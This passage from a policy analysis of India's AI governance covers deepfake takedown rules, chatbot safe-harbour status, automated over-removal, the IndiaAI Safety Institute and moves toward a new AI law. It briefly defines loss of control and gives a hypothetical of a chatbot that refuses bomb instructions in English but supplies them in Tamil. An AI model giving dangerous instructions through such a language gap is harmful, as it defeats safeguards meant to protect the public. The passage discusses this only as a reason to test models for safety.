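2. If an authorised official sends a written notice at 11:00 instead, the deadline is 14:00. An officer acting for the police must hold at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General.
3. If the only complaint comes from a viewer who spots the scam, the platform has 36 hours, until 23:00 the next day.
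4. If the platform refuses, the complainant can appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, which the government set up for such disputes.
5. The platform may suspend the account and, where the law allows, give the uploader's identity to the victim. Cheating by personation carries up to three years in prison.

Rule 4(4) requires large platforms to use automated tools to find copies "exactly identical" to anything they have removed on the order of a court or official. Removing content after a private complaint does not trigger this duty, although the general duty to block unlawful synthetic material may cover the copies. A two-hour limit on removal also cannot help a viewer who has already sent money to a fraudster.

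Politicians still have reason to report deepfakes to the police. On 25 July 2026 Piyush Goyal, Prasada's senior minister at Commerce, said that a deepfake made from footage of him speaking outside Parliament was circulating on social media. Police registered a case the same day, according to Prokerala's *Piyush Goyal files police complaint over AI-generated deepfake video*.

### Whether a chatbot has safe harbour

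All these duties fall on intermediaries, so it matters which AI services are classed as intermediaries. In July 2026 an MP asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries, and whether the government would issue separate guidelines to distinguish systems that give access to other people's content from systems that generate their own. Prasada replied in writing on 29 July that a system's status "depends upon the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law, as *AI Safe Harbour Rules* reported.

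The IT Act defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service with respect to that record. A video site qualifies because it stores videos made by its users. A chatbot is harder to classify because no other person wrote its answer, as when a user types in a neighbour's name and the chatbot invents a criminal record.

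The company could argue that it was serving the user, who supplied the prompt, and that nobody at the company chose the answer. The neighbour could reply that safe harbour is meant for other people's information, and that one route to it excludes services that select or modify what they transmit. If the chatbot made the claim up entirely, the neighbour seems to have the better case. The company's case is stronger if the chatbot was repeating a web page or the user asked for a smear.

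The 2026 rules place duties on any "intermediary" that offers a tool for creating synthetic material, so the drafters evidently assumed that at least some AI generators are intermediaries. If a court decided that an image generator was not an intermediary, the company behind it would escape the labelling duty. The company would also have no safe harbour to lose, so the government's main penalty would not work against it, though it would still face ordinary liability.

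A test based on function is sensible, since the same chatbot may search the web in one reply and write a story in the next. But in his answer Prasada did not explain which functions count or how to treat a reply that does both. On separate guidelines, he said only that any measures the government found necessary would go through the usual procedure. Companies will have to wait for a court to decide how the test applies to them.

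### Labels and detectors

Labels and metadata work best when people are willing to comply. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, and a fraudster can choose software that never adds any. The rules partly account for this by requiring metadata only "to the extent technically feasible". Platforms therefore also need detectors, which make mistakes. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos would mislabel 10,000 out of every 10 lakh.

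The government has responded by funding research. In his August answer, Prasada named Saakshya, a detection system from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras; AI Vishleshak, which aims to improve the detection of forged audio and video; and an IIT Kharagpur project on detecting fake voices in real time. A week earlier he had told the Lok Sabha of 13 approved responsible-AI projects and 6,650 cybersecurity workshops that had reached more than 11.37 lakh people, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026). These figures measure effort, and Parliament would need to know how often the detectors are wrong to judge whether the labelling system can work.

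### Fast removal and lawful speech

Critics mainly object that short deadlines lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments* (2026) argued that platforms will take material down as a precaution to protect their safe harbour, and that they have too little time to judge its context and intent. The incentives support this argument, because a platform risks its safe harbour by leaving up unlawful material but not by removing content in compliance with the 2026 rules, and the user bears the loss if a lawful post is removed.

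The government answered doubts about whether platforms could meet the deadlines by saying that compliance was "not something beyond their capability", ThePrint reported. That is probably true of how fast large platforms can delete a post, but deleting quickly doesn't help them judge whether a realistic video is fraud, satire or news. Amnesty International cited a March 2026 press report that the government was considering a one-hour limit. Amnesty was also responding to a new draft under which platforms would have to follow MeitY's advisories to keep safe harbour.

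Most evidence of how the rules have worked comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Sinha (2026) reports in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* that Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the rise to automated detection of "100% identical copies" rather than to more government orders. This suggests that the rise is linked to rule 4(4), under which large platforms had only to "endeavour" to use such tools until February.

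These numbers do not count deepfakes separately, because Rule 4(4) applies to anything a platform has removed on official orders and Meta's total covers every kind of restricted content. The government's own figures are just as broad. Between March and July 2026, agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses, or nearly 2,000 a day, through Sahyog, the Home Ministry's online portal for takedown notices. State authorities sent 82% of them. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) criticised the portal for lacking transparency and safeguards.

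The automated tools also appear to catch lawful posts. On 25 November Manu Jain of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, asked the Delhi High Court to strike down the automated-blocking rule. Jain's petition lists birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that Meta had made unavailable in India, each carrying the name or picture of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. LiveLaw, a legal news site, has also challenged the rule after losing two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings, and the court issued notice on 19 November (LiveLaw, 2026). Instagram also restricted the account of the cartoonist Satish Acharya from September to October.

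The Youth Congress has an obvious political interest, but a law reporter and a cartoonist had similar problems. Software may be matching a photograph from a banned post and then blocking the same photograph in a harmless one. The court has not yet tested that or any other explanation. Meta, which says it is still refining the system, opposed Jain's petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case to 18 January 2027.

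The legal question is whether the government can order removals this way. The Supreme Court upheld the IT Act's main blocking power in 2015 because it was limited to narrow grounds and had safeguards, including written reasons and a chance for the speaker to be heard. Sinha argues that the government has since built a parallel system outside those limits. Courts have also resisted letting the government decide what is false. The Bombay High Court struck down a 2023 amendment that would have let a government fact-check unit identify "fake, false or misleading" information about the government's business. The Supreme Court refused to suspend that ruling while it hears the government's appeal, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*.

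### The parliamentary committee

Some in Parliament want more laws on deepfakes. In August 2026 the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, led by the BJP MP Nishikant Dubey, reported on the government's response to its earlier recommendations on fake news. According to The Week, the committee welcomed the ministry's "proposed" changes and urged the government to bring them before Parliament soon. The changes included a definition of synthetic information, compulsory labels and metadata, all of which had been in force since 20 February.

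The most likely explanation is that the committee was working from an old reply, because the ministry had told it about draft amendments. The committee may also have wanted Parliament to vote on the measures, which the ministry instead made as rules under an existing Act. Measures passed by Parliament would be harder to change, while the ministry was able to cut the deadline in the rules from 36 hours to three without a bill.

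The committee's earlier report recommended that AI flag suspicious content and that people review it, because software cannot replace human judgement in checking facts. Since 2021, Rule 4(4) has required human oversight of automated tools, including periodic reviews, but it does not require a person to check each post before the software blocks it.

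## AI safety and whether India needs an AI law

Prasada's answers to Parliament also cover AI risks other than fake videos. On 19 December 2025 he told the Rajya Sabha that AI could cause "bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion, and lack of transparency", according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). Most of these problems arise in ordinary uses of AI. For example, a bank's software might reject applicants from one district because the bank had rarely lent there, and neither the applicants nor the branch manager could find out why.

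On 30 July 2026 he told the Lok Sabha about AI-enabled cyberattacks. *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* reported that attackers can use AI to search for weak points automatically, exploit a flaw before its owner repairs it and write convincing fraudulent messages in many languages, all at lower cost than before. He said that in June and July CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, ran ten exercises on attacks that use "frontier" AI (the most advanced models) for 1,470 people from 345 organisations. In June it also issued guidelines requiring equipment makers and technology providers to use AI in testing their security, monitor for threats continuously and manage patches.

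Neither answer, as the news agency ANI reported them, mentions loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it. Prasada may have spoken about it elsewhere, but it has not become part of his ministry's standard account of AI risk. The Ministry of Defence came closer to the subject in evidence to a parliamentary committee about autonomous weapons. It said that machine-learning techniques do not lend themselves to verified decisions and are "likely to result in unintended outcomes", according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

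### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

On 20 December 2024, Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the government saw its planned AI safety institute "as an advisor and not a regulator", and how it would choose the institute's members. Asked a week earlier whether India would have a dedicated AI regulator, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology had failed to say. Its reply to question 2933, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), went out under Prasada's name. The reply goes through the IndiaAI Mission pillar by pillar and discusses the institute only in its last paragraph, which describes a consultation with industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's "framework, scope, and operational model".

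They did not say whether it would advise or regulate, or how anyone would become a member. The ministry had only just consulted people on those points and may not have decided, but it could have told O'Brien that.

The reply also listed eight research projects under the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which officials had picked from more than 2,000 responses. IIT Jodhpur is working on machine unlearning, or removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. IIT Roorkee is generating artificial data to correct biased datasets, and the National Institute of Technology in Raipur is trying to reduce bias in healthcare systems. Other teams are working on privacy, fairness and ways to explain a model's decisions. Judging by the titles, the project closest to general safety testing is Track-LLM, a risk-assessment framework for large language models from the university Amrita Vishwa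 Vidyapeetham and the government's Telecommunication Engineering Center.

Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025, with Prasada present. In *India Takes the Lead* (2025), IndiaAI, the MeitY division that runs the Mission, describes a "hub and spoke" design in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects from the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. Around the time of the announcement, IndiaAI opened a second call for projects, covering watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. In July 2026, Prasada reported 13 approved projects, five more than the first call produced.

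Funding safety research doesn't give an institute the ability to test models or the power to block them. Suppose a foreign chatbot refuses to give bomb-making instructions in English but gives them in Tamil. The institute could pay a university to study why safeguards fail in Indian languages. To catch the fault before the chatbot's release, it would need staff who can test models and a company willing to give them access. To keep the chatbot off the market, it would need legal authority, and IndiaAI's account of the institute's launch doesn't mention any.

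The ministry told the standing committee that the consultation had considered an institute to "rigorously assess AI models". But the launch plan was mainly for organising research, and a project to build stress-testing tools is not the same as routinely testing models before release. So in practice, the answer to O'Brien's question is that the institute can advise but has no evident power to regulate.

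The institute also has little money. The Mission budgets Rs 20.46 crore over five years for the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, about 0.2% of its total, and Rs 102.69 crore for overheads and contingency. Unless the institute has other funding, the pillar's budget must pay for both the institute's own work and the research projects. The computing allocated to one startup, Sarvam, was worth twelve times as much. When IndiaAI announced the institute's launch, it gave no separate budget or staff number for it.

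The IndiaAI Mission's safety work may expand. In June 2026 officials were discussing a larger budget for the Mission and a new structure with safety as one of four pillars, alongside sovereignty, talent and research, according to TelecomLive's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion*.

### The case against a horizontal law

For most of Prasada's time in office, the ministry held that other bodies could already stop harmful uses of AI, which would make an institute's lack of legal powers less important. In March 2025 he told the Lok Sabha that an advisory group was developing a regulatory framework for AI, as Nagar (2025) reported in *Public consultation on 'AI Governance Guidelines Development' completed, over 100 suggestions received*. The process ended on 5 November 2025 with the non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines. In his answer of 19 December, Prasada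 defended the guidelines and argued that India did not need a horizontal AI law, meaning one that covers every sector.

The argument assumes that existing laws already cover the harms AI can do. The ministry named the IT Act, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act and sector-specific rules. As with deepfakes, this is convincing where AI is a new way to commit an old offence, but less so where nobody meant any harm. The Ministry of Agriculture told the standing committee that farmers hesitate to use AI partly because it is unclear who would be liable if a system recommended the wrong dose of fertiliser and the crop failed. A court could probably find an answer in consumer or contract law, but a farmer would have to sue to learn what it was. Even the Guidelines committee claimed only that existing laws could handle "a large number of risks", according to a newspaper report that Singit reposted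 in *Don't need separate law for AI*.

The ministry relies for enforcement on the regulator of each sector, such as the Reserve Bank of India for banks. These regulators know their industries, and the Reserve Bank set up a committee on the responsible use of AI in finance in December 2024. General-purpose models are harder for them to oversee. If a bank, a hospital and a school all use the same model, each regulator can question the organisation it supervises, but none supervises the developer.

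Some uses of AI, such as a private company's software for sorting job applications, have no obvious regulator, even though Prasada named discrimination as one of the risks. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* says the data-protection Act regulates "aspects of profiling and bias", which closes only part of this gap.

The ministry also prefers principles to prescriptive rules because it does not want to stifle innovation. ANI's report of the answer contains no evidence that a law would do so, but the worry is reasonable, since detailed technical rules can be clumsy and quickly become outdated. MeitY dropped its own plan to make labels cover 10% of a synthetic image. Yet less than two months after Prasada's answer, the ministry gave platforms three hours to obey a takedown order and told them to embed metadata in synthetic files. It evidently thinks prescriptive rules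 are worth their drawbacks for some harms. The innovation argument therefore bears more on how broad and detailed a law should be than on whether India should have one.

The last premise is that technology can fill the remaining gaps, which the government calls its techno-legal approach. Prasada told the Rajya Sabha that India "combines legal safeguards with technological solutions" and pays institutions such as the IITs to develop tools for detecting deepfakes, protecting privacy and improving cybersecurity. Software can check far more material than any regulator's staff, but somebody has to use it and act on the results. For example, an audit with ParakhAI, the toolkit for involving citizens in checking algorithms, might show that a welfare office's software wrongly rejects widows' claims, but the Guidelines would not oblige the office to run that audit or reopen the claims.

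The deepfake rules are a better example of the approach because they legally require large platforms to check uploads with technical tools. This is a reason to have more binding law rather than less.

### The claim about high-risk AI

In the same answer, Prasada said the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" and that they create no statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies. These statements are hard to reconcile if the words have their ordinary meaning.

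Suppose a hospital chain wants to use an untested program to decide which emergency patients see a doctor first. The Guidelines recommend an Indian framework for assessing risk, voluntary measures by industry and a system for reporting harm. But the hospital chain can decline the voluntary measures, and people usually report harm after it has happened. The Guidelines do not require an independent expert to check the program beforehand, or give patients a right of appeal if it wrongly sends them to the back of the queue.

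A more generous reading of Prasada's statement is that other laws already restrict such systems. A health regulator may have the power to stop the hospital, and the Guidelines don't change that. But that restriction comes from health law and would exist even if MeitY had never published the Guidelines. Prasada could accurately have said that the Guidelines do not exempt high-risk AI from existing law. His actual words, which ANI put in its headline, suggest a barrier that the Guidelines don't contain.

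### From "not at this stage" to a new law

The ministry left open the possibility of a law. Prasada said in his answer that a horizontal law was not required "at this stage". Under the Guidelines' timetable, the government was to look for gaps in regulation first, amend laws in the medium term and adopt new ones in the long term to deal with "emerging risks and capabilities", according to a Hindustan Times report carried by Magzter. Within about seven months, Vaishnaw was calling for a new law.

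Parliament's standing committee had already recommended, in its report of 30 March 2026, that ministers "explore the possibility" of a comprehensive law against AI misuse and consider age limits on some platforms. Singh (2026) reported in *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law* that the ministry had considered existing measures sufficient, including the data-protection rules and the new three-hour limit for removing deepfakes. That position was odd because the government was also working on a Digital India Act, which PRS Legislative Research described as a new legal framework for issues that include AI.

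Within a month, officials were taking a different line. The government had set up an Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, and senior officials expected it to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models and chatbots. The framework would apply to every company offering AI in India, according to Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*. One official said that rules existed for internet companies but that AI "presents a different set of challenges". Such a framework would cover developers that no sector regulator supervises.

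Vaishnaw went further in June, telling a news agency, "I do think there is a requirement for a new law." He said the IT Act dates from 2000 and the world of AI is very different (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). In early July, MeitY's Secretary, S. Krishnan, said existing laws had dealt with the first challenges from AI but that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks evolved (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026).

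On 29 July, seven weeks after Vaishnaw's remarks appeared, Prasada answered the question about separate guidelines for chatbots by saying only that any necessary measures would follow the usual procedure. This does not necessarily mean he disagreed with Vaishnaw, because the ministry had no bill to announce and a written promise of one would have counted as an assurance to Parliament.

### What changed the ministry's mind

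Vaishnaw has not explained the timing. His argument about the age of the IT Act applied equally in December 2025, when the ministry told the Rajya Sabha that existing laws were enough. Deepfakes don't explain the timing well either, because the ministry had worried about them since 2023 and had just written rules for them.

Cyberattacks by people using the most advanced models fit the dates better. Prasada's July answer listed an April 2026 CERT-In advisory on "frontier AI-driven" cyber risks, a May blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks and the June guidelines for technology companies. The first signs of a new law appeared in the same three months. The ministry was still defending existing law in late March, so whatever changed its mind probably happened that spring.

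Officials also worried at the time that foreign governments or companies might cut off India's access to advanced AI. TelecomLive reported in June that recent restrictions had strengthened this concern. But that is mainly a reason to fund Indian computing and models, and a law regulating AI companies would do little to help. The standing committee's report may have made it easier for Vaishnaw to change course, though the ministry had resisted the committee's view when the committee first expressed it. The cyber explanation is the most likely of these, but it rests on the order of events rather than on anything Vaishnaw has said.

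### The delayed consultation paper

On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported that it would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, so he had kept that term but dropped the claim that existing law was enough. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he wanted the paper to focus on safety and said industry would have to take the main responsibility for tackling the risks.

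In a speech two weeks later, on 23 October, Vaishnaw said the risks of AI had reached the point where legislation was necessary, according to the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026). By then he was promising the paper in the "coming weeks". He also said that human oversight should extend across AI systems and urged the leading AI countries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). These remarks come closer to addressing the problem of losing control than anything in Prasada's two answers on risk. But Vaishnaw set out no draft obligations, so it is unclear whether he wants a horizontal law, a replacement for parts of the IT Act or something narrower.

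The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December. The ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. That concern is a good reason to review a draft about AI safety, but the paper was by then four weeks past Vaishnaw's deadline.

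Prasada seems to have said nothing in public about the planned law since October. His last known position is therefore the one in the ministry's December 2025 answer, which Vaishnaw has since abandoned, and in the noncommittal July reply.
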